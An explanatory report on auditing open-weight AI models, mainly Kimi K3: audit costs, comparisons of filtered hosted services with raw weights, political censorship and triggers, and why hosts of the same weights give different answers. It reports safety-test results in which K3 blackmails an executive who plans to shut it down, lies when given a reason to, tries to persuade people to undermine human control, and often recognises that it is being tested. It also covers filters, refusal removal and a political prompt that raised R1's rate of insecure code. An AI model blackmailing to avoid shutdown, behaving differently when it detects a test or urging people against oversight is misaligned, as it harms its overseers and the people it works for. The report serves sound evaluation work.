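K3.1 Pro came out about 100 days after K3's weights. Its extra training changed the model, so results on K3 may not apply to it. An auditor who wants current results has to pay to run the tests again.

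### What an audit costs

Hyperstack paid $64 an hour for its 32 H100s, or $2 per chip. This was a spot price, which means that the provider can take the machines back at any time. If the cluster writes $R$ tokens per second in total, a million tokens of output cost

$$\frac{64 \times 10^6}{3600 \, R} \text{ dollars}$$

Speed is the least certain part of the estimates below. The vLLM project measured 111 tokens per second for a single request on eight GB300s, which are much newer than H100s and have faster links between chips. The estimates assume 20 tokens per second per request on the H100 cluster. With ten requests at once, $R$ is 200 and a million tokens cost about $89. If the cluster ran five times as fast, they would cost a fifth as much.

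A text benchmark of 200 questions, each answered five times with an average of 20,000 tokens of reasoning and answer per attempt, requires generating 20 million tokens. This takes 28 hours and costs about $1,800. Moonshot's own API charges $15 per million output tokens for K3, so the same answers would cost $300 there, excluding the short prompts.

Long agent runs can occupy the cluster for days. In the simulated network attack that the British and American institutes used to test K3, the model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each, TechInformed reports. If each attempt uses its full allowance over 1,000 turns, and the model reads 99,000 tokens of history and writes 1,000 new ones per turn, writing the million new tokens takes 14 hours per attempt. Only one such attempt fits in the cluster's memory at a time, so all ten take nearly six days and cost about $8,900, not counting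 time spent reading the history or waiting for tools.

Through the API, ten attempts would cost about $710. This assumes that 90% of the input is text that the service has recently processed and kept, for which Moonshot charges $0.30 per million tokens instead of $3. Moonshot reports that this share is above 90% for coding work. If the service had kept nothing, the attempts would cost about $3,100.

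The obstacle to fine-tuning K3 is memory. Training every parameter with the usual method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, for the weights, the gradients and the optimiser's records. For K3 that comes to 45 TB, the combined memory of 560 H100s, which cost about $27,000 a day at $2 per chip-hour. Software isn't an obstacle. On the day the weights came out, LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) announced a program for training K3 by reinforcement learning.

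Freezing the weights and training a small set of added parameters, called an adapter, costs much less. If an auditor uses 64 H100s and 10 million tokens of training text, and each chip reaches 5% of a peak of $10^{15}$ operations per second, the calculation takes about half an hour at six operations per active parameter per token. Setup and failed attempts would take far longer, so a day's rental, about $3,100, is a more realistic budget.

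These figures exclude salaries, and the work is fiddly. At launch, vLLM could support K3 only through a prebuilt software package because the program depended on several unreleased components.

The API is cheaper because a commercial host serves many customers at once. To match Moonshot's price of $15 per million output tokens, the rented cluster would have to generate about 1,200 tokens per second, or 37 per chip. The vLLM project reports more than 2,000 tokens per second per GPU on GB300s in its highest-throughput configuration. An auditor with one list of questions can rarely keep a cluster that busy.

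### Saving in the wrong place

Auditors may limit the length of answers because of high prices, but with K3 this can distort the results. The vLLM project warns that low scores come more often from answers that were cut off than from wrong ones. With generous limits, it measured 93.9% on GPQA-Diamond, close to the 93.5% that Moonshot AI reports. In agent runs, K3 occasionally writes a tool request in a format that the serving software fails to recognise, and the request comes back empty. An auditor who doesn't check for this may record a software fault as a failure of the model.

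Reading the model's internals requires more storage and often changes to the software. Saving one 16-bit vector per layer for every token takes 1.3 MB per token, or 27 TB for the 20-million-token benchmark, about 17 times the size of the model. A log of the selected experts and their routing weights takes only around 120 GB. Serving programs gain much of their speed by merging several steps into one without saving the intermediate results, so auditors who need those results have to modify the program or use a slower one.

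### Three cheaper routes

A heavily quantized copy needs less hardware. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* stores the experts at 2.5 bits per parameter and runs on a single server with eight H200s, with room for about 700,000 tokens. The auditor still has white-box access, but to a different model from the one Moonshot released. K3 was trained at four bits, which did not prepare it for 2.5. If the copy answers a dangerous question or fails a task, the auditor has to run the original to find out whether it would do the same.

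Benchmark averages are only limited evidence that a quantized copy behaves like the original. The Kimi K2.6 copy, which was converted to another four-bit format, scored 89.05% in its makers' test on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, against 89.62% for the official weights. The small gap is the net result of some answers getting worse and others getting better, so many more answers may have changed. MMLU also doesn't test refusals or long agent runs, and switching between four-bit formats is a much milder change than going down to 2.5 bits.

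An auditor who uses a third-party host needs no hardware. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that on the day K3 was released, seven providers offered it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts, and most charged the same as Moonshot. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Moonshot's own API charges a third less for the newer K3.1 Pro, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. But an auditor who relies on a third-party host again has only black-box access and has to trust the host to run the right files with the right settings, and hosts of the same weights can give different answers.

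A shared research facility can give auditors white-box access without the rental bill. The US National Deep Inference Fabric runs open models on its own machines and lets researchers read and change the activations remotely. Auditors can only use the models the facility has loaded, and size limits which models it can load. *Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from the Bulgarian supercomputing centre Discoverer, explains how to run a one-trillion-parameter model on one server with eight H200s. K3's files are 433 GB too big for the same server.

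Because of these costs, many audits of open models still run through a hosted API. Researchers who use white-box methods tend to reserve them for small models, as Casademunt and colleagues did. Liu and colleagues relied on an outside service to train DeepSeek-V3.1.

An auditor can combine the two routes, because a reference copy doesn't have to run for the whole audit. Renting Hyperstack's cluster for three hours costs $192 and, at the speed assumed above, produces about two million tokens from the published weights. The auditor can compare this output with a host's answers to the same prompts before paying the host to run the rest of the audit.

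## Do results change when a model is tested through a filtered service and from its weights?

A paired test sends the same prompts to a company's service and to a model run from the published weights. If the results differ, the cause is a difference between the two routes, such as a provider filter, a setting or the host's software. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) reports a paired test of Kimi K3. Agarwal self-published the audit under the name Anzen Research two weeks after Moonshot released the weights.

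### Two routes to Kimi K3

One set of runs used Moonshot's own service, with K3's reasoning on and Moonshot's filter active. The other used Together, a third-party host running the official four-bit weights, with reasoning off and no filter. Every test was a single exchange without tools, at each provider's default sampling settings. GPT-5.4 graded most of the answers, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a second grader.

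The main tests work as follows:

- **Blackmail:** in a scenario from Anthropic's research on agentic misalignment, the model reads a company's email. It learns that an executive plans to shut it down, and also that he is having an affair. The grader checks whether the model uses the affair as a threat.
- **MASK** gives the model a reason to say something false and scores how often it stays honest.
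- **APE** asks the model to persuade someone of a claim or a course of action, some of them harmful, and counts how often it tries.
- **XSTest** mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound alarming, to find out whether a model refuses the right ones.

| Test | Size | Moonshot's service (filter on, reasoning on) | Weights at Together (no filter, reasoning off) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 100 runs per route | 4% | 22% or 26%, depending on the grading method |
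| MASK honesty score | 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.508 |
| APE: tries to persuade people to undermine human control | 600 in all categories | 7% | 95% |
| APE: tries to persuade people of plainly harmful things | 600 in all categories | 0% | 58% |
| XSTest: harmless requests not answered | 250 | 70% | 4% |
| XSTest: unsafe requests not answered | 250 | 98% | 86.5% |

Chance doesn't explain the gap in blackmail rates. The 95% confidence interval is 1.1 to 9.9% for the service and, even using the lower of the two figures for the weights, about 14 to 31% for the weights. But other models differed from one another by much more than K3's two routes did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never blackmailed anyone, GPT-4o did in 13% of runs, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did in 98%.

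Agarwal also ran two scenarios from the same family on the weights, one in which the model can leak confidential documents and one in which it can let the executive die. K3 did neither in 100 runs of each. On StrongREJECT, a set of jailbreak prompts where lower scores are safer, K3 scored 0.048, close to GPT-4o's 0.053 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's 0.032.

K3 usually recognised the blackmail scenario as a test. Agarwal read 100 transcripts himself and found that K3 explicitly said so in every one. It used the phrase "agentic misalignment" in 42 and named Anthropic in 53. The blackmail figures therefore describe how K3 behaves in a well-known test that it can identify, and its behaviour in a real company could be better or worse. But recognising a test doesn't by itself predict whether K3 will misbehave. When run from its weights, K3 identified the test in 91% of blackmail runs and 98% of the runs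 where the executive could die, and it misbehaved only in the blackmail runs.

### Why the filter can't take the credit

It's tempting to conclude that Moonshot's filter keeps K3 from blackmailing people. The runs don't support that, because reasoning changed along with the filter:

| Blackmail rate | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter on (Moonshot)** | 4% | not run |
| **Filter off (Together)** | not run | 22–26% |

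Call the two measured rates $m_{\text{service}}$ and $m_{\text{weights}}$, and let $m_{\text{new}}$ be the rate for the weights at Together with reasoning on. The measured difference then splits into two parts:

$$m_{\text{weights}} - m_{\text{service}} = \underbrace{(m_{\text{weights}} - m_{\text{new}})}_{\text{turning reasoning off}} + \underbrace{(m_{\text{new}} - m_{\text{service}})}_{\text{removing the filter and changing host}}$$

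If the new run gave 5%, nearly all of the difference would come from turning reasoning off, whereas a result of 22% would mean nearly all of it came from the filter and the host. Agarwal's published numbers are consistent with both outcomes, so this run of 100 would be more useful for separating the two explanations than another thousand of the existing kind.

Filling the other empty cell would show whether the filter matters more when K3 can't reason first. Moonshot may not allow that test, since at launch it offered K3 only at its highest reasoning effort.

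Even with all four cells filled, the comparison couldn't separate the filter's effect from the host's, because different hosts can give different answers from the same weights without any filtering. To isolate the filter, someone has to run the same prompts on the same machines with the filter on and then off, and only Moonshot can do that with its own filter. An outsider can partly narrow down the cause of a difference between Together's and Moonshot's answers by comparing Together's with those of a reference copy under the same settings. If those two agree, Together's hosting probably isn't the cause, though Moonshot's could be.

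In the discussion section, Agarwal attributes the changes in blackmail and honesty to the "reasoning channel" and the change in refusals of harmless requests to the filter. Only the second explanation has direct evidence. Moonshot's service returned no text for most of the harmless XSTest requests and for 93.1% of the questions in a biology test. A model that declines normally writes a sentence saying so, so an empty answer looks much more like a block. Without the filter, K3 refused only 4% of the harmless requests.

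Empty answers can have other causes. For example, a reasoning model returns nothing if it uses up its token limit before starting its visible answer. Many APIs return a stop reason with each answer, a short code that records why the text ended. An auditor who logs this code can tell these cases apart.

Blocks also distort the other rows of the table. A blocked prompt returns an empty answer, which passes MASK and APE because it contains no lie and no attempt at persuasion. Agarwal gives the share of empty answers for the biology test but not for MASK or APE, so the 0.94 and the 7% could partly reflect empty answers.

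An input filter that blocked the prompts can't explain the difference in the blackmail results, because K3 wrote about the scenario in all 100 transcripts that Agarwal read. Those transcripts are evidently from the runs on Moonshot's service, since the two graders found statements of test awareness in 93 and 73 of them, the same figures he reports for those runs. The remaining possible explanations are reasoning, the host and an output filter.

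Agarwal describes the results from Moonshot's service as a lower bound on K3's misbehaviour. That is plausible for the filter, which can only remove answers. Longer reasoning could increase or decrease misbehaviour, since it may lead a model to adopt a bad plan or to reject one.

### How far to trust the audit

Agarwal posted most of the logs, so readers can check much of the work. According to the summary, all of them are public, but the methods section excludes K3's answers to individual questions in the two knowledge tests. The XSTest figures in an appendix, 44.177 and 98.000, don't match those in the main text. A refusal rate of 86.5% also can't come from 250 prompts answered once, because that would be 216.25 refusals. It does fit 200 prompts, the number of unsafe prompts in the original XSTest.

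The check on the graders is limited because Agarwal was the only human reader and he answered yes for all 100 transcripts. It can show how often the graders missed a statement of awareness (7 and 27 times), but not how often they reported one that wasn't there.

The differences between the two routes are still large, but these caveats mean that a second team needs to check the exact figures. Moonshot had not yet replied to the request for comment that Agarwal sent four days before publication.

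An audit of open weights can still depend on a closed service. OpenAI revoked Agarwal's API key for "prohibitive biological use" after he sent OpenAI questions and answers from biology tests to grade. He found no sign that OpenAI had blocked or cut any of the grading before then. If OpenAI had revoked the key earlier, he would have lost his main grader mid-audit, but he would still have had K3.

### The government test of K3 from before the release

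When UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 in July 2026, they had only the hosted version and ran only some of their cyber tests. The ExploitBench tasks behind K3's cyber rating use real security flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Models earn credit for milestones, from reproducing a crash up to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. K3 never reached arbitrary code execution, while the strongest American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

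The simulated company network has about 20 machines, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to take it over. K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2 on average and completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven. These rates are rough because there were so few attempts, and one success in ten is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The network also has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there is weaker evidence that a model could take over a well-guarded company's network.

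The institutes tested versions of the American models with the provider safeguards off. They couldn't download K3, but they report that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks, so blocks probably don't explain its lower scores. A few weeks later, Moonshot's service left nearly all of Agarwal's biology questions unanswered. The filter may cover biology more strictly than hacking, or Moonshot may have changed it in between, but outsiders can't tell which from a hosted service.

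With the weights, the institutes could run the rest of their tests, which would narrow the wide margin on K3's overall rating. They updated their assessment on 12 August, 16 days after the release, but its results still come from the hosted version.

### Political censorship in the app and in the weights

Chinese models can be censored in different ways by the service that hosts them and in their weights. In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model, the magazine Wired asked R1 politically sensitive questions in DeepSeek's app, on the hosting service Together, and on one of Wired's own computers. In the app, R1 sometimes began a detailed answer, for example about how the Chinese authorities treat journalists, but then the text vanished and a message suggesting a change of subject replaced it.

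A model can't delete what it has already written, so an output filter in DeepSeek's service removed the text that vanished. No text vanished when Wired ran the weights elsewhere. Some answers from those copies still followed the Chinese government's line, which R1 must have learned in training.

CAISI has measured the learned part more systematically. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models repeated about four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models used for comparison. In December 2025 it published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model. That evaluation used a larger set of questions, so the scores in the two reports aren't comparable, but CAISI also ran DeepSeek's R1-0528 on the new questions.

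The score is the average share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points that a model's answers agree with. For K2 Thinking it was about 26% in Chinese, roughly the same as for R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model that CAISI had tested. In English it was 7%, so an auditor who tested only in English would have called K2 Thinking relatively uncensored. In Spanish and Arabic it was lower still.

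The gap between languages could come from the training text, since Chinese-language sources on these subjects are themselves censored. On a hosted service, it could also come from a filter that looks for Chinese keywords. CAISI doesn't state in its summary how it ran K2 Thinking, but because Moonshot published the weights, anyone can check whether the gap persists without a hosted filter by asking the downloaded model in both languages.

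The score also measures only agreement with talking points. Judging by its definition, a model that refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square would look uncensored, as would DeepSeek's app whenever it deleted an answer. A fuller measurement of censorship needs separate counts of answers that repeat the official line, refusals by the model, and blocks by the service.

### A political trigger in code

In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 to write programs, varying only the description of who they were for. It ran the raw weights so that any effect it found would come from the model rather than a filter in DeepSeek's API. The study combined 50 programming tasks with 121 descriptions and ran each combination five times.

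When the prompt mentioned nothing political, 19% of the programs R1 wrote had serious security flaws. The figure rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. When the customer was Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans, R1 refused 45% of the time, sometimes after working out a full plan in its reasoning. No filter was running, so both the plan and the refusal had to come from the weights.

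The refusals are the stronger finding, since a rate of 45% is unlikely to arise by chance. The figure for flawed code needs more caution. With 250 programs per description, 27.2% is 68 flawed programs, compared with about 48 at the ordinary rate. That difference is notable for one description chosen in advance, but among about 120 descriptions, the worst would reach about 25% by chance alone. Anyone who can run the weights could get a clear answer by generating several thousand new programs with the Tibet prompt.

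The effect, if real, may not be deliberate. Training a model to respond negatively to certain names could also degrade its work on related subjects. Auditors can use the weights to establish that R1 behaves this way, but not why DeepSeek trained it as it did.

### When a block looks like inability

Agarwal's audit gives a clear example of a block lowering a capability score. He gave several models WMDP-bio, a test of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology that could help someone make a weapon. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 26.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A reader who saw only the score would think that Sonnet had no knowledge of the subject.

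In fact the provider had blocked 757 of the questions, and the scoring counted every block as a wrong answer. Sonnet answered the other 516 and got about 336 right, or 65.1%. (Agarwal prints an interval of 62.4 to 67.7% for this, which would be right for 1,273 answers. For 516 it's about 61 to 69%.)

The 65.1% isn't Sonnet's true score either. A filter doesn't pick questions at random, and those it let through may be easier or harder than the rest. The data do set firm limits. If Sonnet would have got every blocked question wrong, its score is 26.4%. If it would have got them all right, it is

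$$\frac{336 + 757}{1273} = 85.9\%$$

K3 scored 88.9%, which is higher than Sonnet could have scored on this test, whatever the filter hid. GPT-4o's 85.0% falls within Sonnet's range of possible scores, so we can't tell from these data which of those two would score higher without the filter.

Agarwal also fitted a statistical model to all 1,273 questions to rank GPT-4o, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Sonnet by ability, and Sonnet came last. Unless the fit left out the blocked questions, Sonnet's last place on the biology test may be due more to the filter than to its knowledge of biology.

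The same problem affects a comparison that helped promote an open-weight model. The French company Mistral launched a preview of Mistral Large 4, which has 1 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters, on 6 October 2026. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reports Mistral's claim that Large 4 solved 93% of Cybench, a set of exercises from hacking competitions, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused parts of the task.

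ITPro attaches the near-zero scores to Cybench, but they appear under a different test in results from Artificial Analysis. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* prints those results, including these four models:

| Model | CWE-Bench-AA | DeepsecBench-AA | CyberGym-E2E-AA | Cyber Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 57% | 24% | 78% | 53 |
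| Mistral Large 4 Preview | 51% | 16% | 82% | 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra (declined some tasks) | 63% | 37% | 0% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (with fallback; declined some tasks) | 58% | 27% | 1% | 29 |

Astra and Opus 5.5 both beat Large 4 on the first two tests and got almost nothing on the third. The scores in the last column match a plain average of the three tests, so a zero on one test can lower a model's score by up to a third of the maximum. To match Large 4 on the index, Astra would have needed 49% on CyberGym-E2E-AA and Opus 5.5 would have needed 64%. Luna, another OpenAI model, scored 78% on that test even though it did worse than Astra on the other two. Astra could very likely have reached 49% if it had attempted the tasks.

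How unlikely that is depends on how many tasks Astra declined, which the table doesn't give. "Declined some tasks" could mean nearly all of them or only half. If Astra had attempted half and failed every one, part of its zero would reflect real inability. Opus 5.5's label also complicates the comparison, because its 1% may include the fallback model's work.

Mistral still has a reasonable point. A company that defends its own software often has to exploit a flaw to prove it is real, and a service that blocks this work is no use for the job, however capable the underlying model. The 0% figure is the right one for that customer, but it doesn't measure what Astra could do for someone who got past the safeguards.

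The effect can reverse the usual ranking of open and closed models. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. On the Cyber Index, however, several open models rank above the newest closed ones. An analyst who read the index as a measure of ability would conclude that open models had overtaken closed ones in hacking.

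### Willing to do what?

Refusal rates have problems too, because they depend on what the tester asks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful uses) when the nonprofit SaferAI evaluated it. SaferAI placed the model a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in ability.

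Ability is easier to measure in a model that never refuses. GLM-5.2 tried every task it failed, so each failure means it couldn't do the task, at least with SaferAI's prompts and tools. When another model declines some of the same tasks, a failure could mean that it refused or that it lacked the skill, so the difference between the two models' scores overstates or understates the difference in skill. If the tester counts refusals as failures, the cautious model looks weaker than it is, and the open model seems to have caught up more than it has.

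Other tests support a gap of several months. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which was then six months old. For *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular ran its own installation of the model, so no provider filter could interfere. GLM-5.2 did best on short technical tasks. It also solved three tasks that required several steps of exploitation and a change of plan after the first attempt failed.

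GLM-5.2 does refuse some requests, despite SaferAI's "refused none" result. In CAISI's safeguard tests, it declined most of the openly malicious requests but none of the exploit-writing tasks. Its training evidently taught it to react to stated bad intentions, which technical tasks often lack. SaferAI's result agrees with CAISI's on the exploit tasks, but would have been very different on CAISI's malicious requests.

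Mistral's figures for Large 4 have the same feature. Mistral released the weights in late October with the slogan *Built for Coders, Trusted by Defenders*. According to the Russian news article *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), Mistral reports that the model refuses an average of 96.6% of malicious requests across three tests, the highest rate of any open model. A model can refuse nearly all such requests and still solve 82% of a hacking test if the test's tasks read like ordinary security work.

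The article also reports Mistral's warning that the safeguards in its API don't carry over when customers host the model themselves. Anyone who plans to run the weights needs to know whether the 96.6% was measured with those safeguards on. There is a similar problem with the hacking scores, because Artificial Analysis tested the October preview and Mistral trained the model for three more weeks before releasing the weights. The 82% comes from a hosted version, so the downloadable model needs to be tested separately.

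### Scoring capability and willingness separately

An auditor can avoid most of these mistakes by sorting every attempt into one of five outcomes before calculating any score:

| Outcome | How to recognise it | What it is evidence about |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Empty or standard message, often with a stop reason | The service |
| Refusal | The model writes that it won't do the task | The model's willingness |
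| Technical fault | Cut-off answer, lost tool request, crash | The test setup; run it again |
| Failed attempt | The model tries and gets it wrong | The model's capability |
| Success | The model tries and gets it right | The model's capability |

Suppose that, after repeating the faulty runs, the auditor has $N$ tasks. The service blocked $B$ of them, the model refused $R$ and attempted $A$, and $S$ of the attempts succeeded. The usual headline score, $S/N$, is a product of three rates:

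$$\frac{S}{N} = \underbrace{\frac{N-B}{N}}_{\text{let through}} \times \underbrace{\frac{A}{A+R}}_{\text{willing}} \times \underbrace{\frac{S}{A}}_{\text{capable}}$$

Suppose a service blocks 40 of 100 tasks, and the model refuses 15 of the remaining 60, attempts 45 and solves 36. The headline score is 36%, but the model attempted 75% of the tasks that reached it and solved 80% of those it attempted. A second model that attempts all 100 tasks and solves 36 gets the same headline score with less than half the success rate per attempt. A customer might find the two models equally useful, but a government that worries about someone bypassing the filter should worry much more about the first.

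The 80% applies only to the tasks that the model attempted. Without blocks or refusals, its success rate over all 100 tasks would be between 36%, if it failed every blocked or refused task, and 91%, if it solved them all. Publishing that range along with the three rates requires no extra testing and keeps readers from mistaking refusals or blocks for a lack of ability.

An auditor can compare two models by scoring them only on the tasks both attempted. This avoids unfairly counting blocked tasks as errors, but the shared tasks are still only those the filter let through. Agarwal's public logs would allow this comparison for Sonnet, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 Pro, because their answers have matching question numbers.

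The range narrows only if the model attempts more of the tasks. An auditor with published weights can run the model without the filter and then train away its refusals, until $B$ and $R$ are close to zero. With a closed model, the auditor needs the developer to provide a version without safeguards, as the two government institutes received. An outsider with an ordinary API key can reword the tasks to sound more innocent, but this also changes what the test measures.

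ExploitBench's milestones also help, because they record how far a model gets towards a working exploit. A model that reproduces the crash and then declines to go further still shows some of its skill, whereas pass-or-fail scoring would not distinguish it from a model that never understood the flaw.

The five outcomes don't separate a model that can't do a task from one that can but does it badly, because the auditor records both as failed attempts. CrowdStrike's result for R1, if it holds up, is an example of the second case. R1 wrote safer code for the same tasks when the prompt didn't mention Tibet, so a lack of skill doesn't explain its extra failures. CrowdStrike could tell only because it had also tested R1 on neutral versions of the tasks. An auditor who suspects the same of another model can either run such a baseline or train a copy of the weights on correct solutions to similar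 tasks and check whether its score jumps after very few examples.

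## Why do different hosts of the same weights give different answers?

Agarwal's audit of Kimi K3 left open the possibility that Moonshot and Together, the two hosts he used, run the same weights differently. Gaps between hosts can be large. In August 2025 Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b the same mathematics exam 32 times on each of 11 hosts. The median score was 93.3% on six hosts, 80.0% on Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% on a host called CompactifAI (reported in Willison, 2025, *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*).

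A host could also swap in another model on purpose, but most differences between hosts' answers have more ordinary causes, which can arise at every step of processing a request.

### From the chat template to the chip

The host's **chat template** joins the user's messages into one text, with markers that show where each turn begins. Developers train a model on a particular template, so a host with an outdated one gives the model input in an unfamiliar format. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmarks, lists this among the reasons scores differ.

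The format is stricter when a conversation includes tool calls. In Kimi K2's format, each earlier call must have an ID like "functions.search:0". Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* explains that IDs in other formats can lead the model to write malformed calls. Moonshot's API corrects the IDs before they reach the model, and other hosts have to know to do the same.

After the model generates its output, the host's software has to find the tool call in it. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on a tool-calling test, compared with 37% for a copy that Artificial Analysis ran itself. It attributes the gap to how the hosts parse and format the calls.

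**Length limits.** Gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for some answers on the science test GPQA-Diamond, and Epoch AI had to drop several hosts that allow fewer. Other hosts advertised a high limit but cut answers off before reaching it. For GLM-5.2, Artificial Analysis found that the hosts with the tightest limits scored at most half as much as its own copy on a set of very hard questions.

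Some differences between hosts come from sampling settings and reasoning effort. After Moonshot released K2 Thinking, users reported odd benchmark scores, and the company traced many of them to wrong sampling settings. Its API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model reasons. Azure's score of 80.0% came from an old version of vLLM that ignored the requested reasoning effort and used medium effort for every request. After Microsoft updated the software, the score rose to 93.3%.

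**Quantization.** CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models, which probably explains its 36.7%. Milder quantization is harder to notice. Moonshot tests for it with mathematics problems that allow answers of up to 98,304 tokens, because short tests can miss the damage. Each token depends on the ones before it, so small errors are more likely to affect a long answer.

**Software and hardware.** Durner, a blogger, ran security tests on the smaller gpt-oss-20b using two set-ups, and the results sometimes differed by 10 percentage points or more. He changed both the chip and the serving software, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Epoch AI says that even changing how a model is divided among chips has a small but measurable effect.

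That last effect comes from rounding. Chips store only a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. If a chip keeps three digits, $(100 + 0.4) + 0.4$ gives 100, because the chip rounds 100.4 down each time. But $100 + (0.4 + 0.4)$ gives 101.

### How other users' requests change an answer

At temperature zero (greedy decoding), the same prompt should always get the same answer, but on most hosts it doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the variation to the other requests that the server is handling:

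1. The server runs requests that arrive at about the same time through the model together, as a batch.
2. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, which a user can't see or control.
3. The software divides the work in whatever way is fastest for that batch size. In a large batch, one core of the chip can do all the additions for a given result. In a small batch many cores would be idle, so the software may split a sum among several of them and then add up the partial sums.
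4. Splitting the sum changes the order of the additions, and with it the rounding.
5. Slightly different numbers go into the next layer.

Answers vary on a public service because the set of requests the server receives varies. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests returns the same answers. Thinking Machines Lab disputes a common explanation, that the variation comes from cores finishing in a random order. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a GPU, gave exactly the same result every time.

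### A near-tie between two experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a rounding difference can change which experts process a token. In the small layer from the first section, the router selects two of four experts. It always selects expert 1, which has a score of 0.9. Experts 3 and 4 are nearly tied for second place.

The router gets expert 3's score by adding 0.600 and four terms of 0.0004. The exact total is 0.6016, but the chip keeps only three digits. Expert 4's score is 0.601 no matter how the chip adds it up. Suppose expert 1's output is $(10, 0)$, expert 3's is $(0, 5)$ and expert 4's is $(0, -5)$.

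| | Large batch | Small batch |
|---|---|---|
| How the chip adds up expert 3's score | One core adds the terms in order, and each 0.0004 disappears in rounding | A second core first adds the four small terms to get 0.0016 |
| Expert 3's score | 0.600 | 0.602 |
| Experts selected | 1 and 4 | 1 and 3 |
| Output of the layer | about (6, −2) | about (6, 2) |

A difference of 0.002 in one score reversed the sign of the layer's second output. The same rounding difference would hardly matter without a near-tie. If expert 3 were selected both times, the second output would be 2.000 in one case and 2.004 in the other.

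A flip usually has a smaller effect in K3, because it replaces only the lowest-ranked of 16 selected experts. But each token passes through 92 routers, so a 20,000-token answer has 1.84 million opportunities for a flip. A flip in an early layer changes the input to every later layer, which can cause more flips. If the two most likely next tokens are close in probability, the model may choose the other one, and the rest of the answer then continues from different text.

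Some MoE systems have a second, cruder way for users to affect one another. They cap how many tokens an expert can process per batch, typically at

$$C = c \, \frac{N k}{n}$$

for $N$ tokens, $n$ experts, $k$ selections per token and a safety margin $c$. With 8 tokens, 4 experts, 2 selections each and a margin of 1.25, each expert has room for 5 tokens. If 7 tokens select expert 1, two of them have to do without it, and which two may depend on who else is using the service. More careful arithmetic can't fix this. It depends on the design, though, and current open-source serving programs generally let every token reach the experts that the router selected.

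### One prompt, 80 answers

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to a Qwen3 MoE model with 235 billion total parameters and 22 billion active ones. The 1,000-token responses included 80 distinct versions, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

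The researchers then replaced the routines that add numbers in a batch-dependent order with batch-invariant ones, which keep the order fixed. All 1,000 answers were identical. Since they changed only the arithmetic, capacity limits can't have caused the variation. The post gives no data on which experts the routers selected, so it's unclear how much of the variation came from routing flips. Dense models vary too. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that a dense model with 8 billion parameters produced up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials, but only one with batch-invariant routines.

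The fix slows the model down. In Thinking Machines Lab's test on the same small dense model, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix, and 42 seconds with an improved version. LMSYS reduced the average slowdown to 34%. At that rate, the 200-question K3 benchmark priced earlier would take about 38 hours instead of 28 and cost about $600 more.

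It is less clear whether the fix would work on K3. In September 2025, LMSYS's serving program, SGLang, offered it only for dense models. *Batch-invariance* (Yang, In and Zhang, 2025) tested the first vLLM version on several small models and found that none was batch-invariant on the authors' machines, but it didn't try the model vLLM's developers had used. Support has since widened. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* lists several large MoE models as tested, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss-120b, and covers AMD and Intel chips as well as NVIDIA's. It lists no Kimi model and still describes the feature as beta. An auditor of K3 should therefore test the fix first, by sending the same prompt alone and then among many others and comparing the answers.

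Batch effects are about as likely to improve an answer as to worsen it, so they mostly cancel out in an average over many questions. They can explain why two hosts answer one question differently, but they are unlikely to explain why Azure scored 13 points below the others.

### How far apart the hosts are

Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosts, four times each. According to The Decoder's reading of Epoch's chart, GLM-4.6, an older model from Z.ai, scored around 80% on Together and Fireworks but below 40% on Mancer and AtlasCloud.

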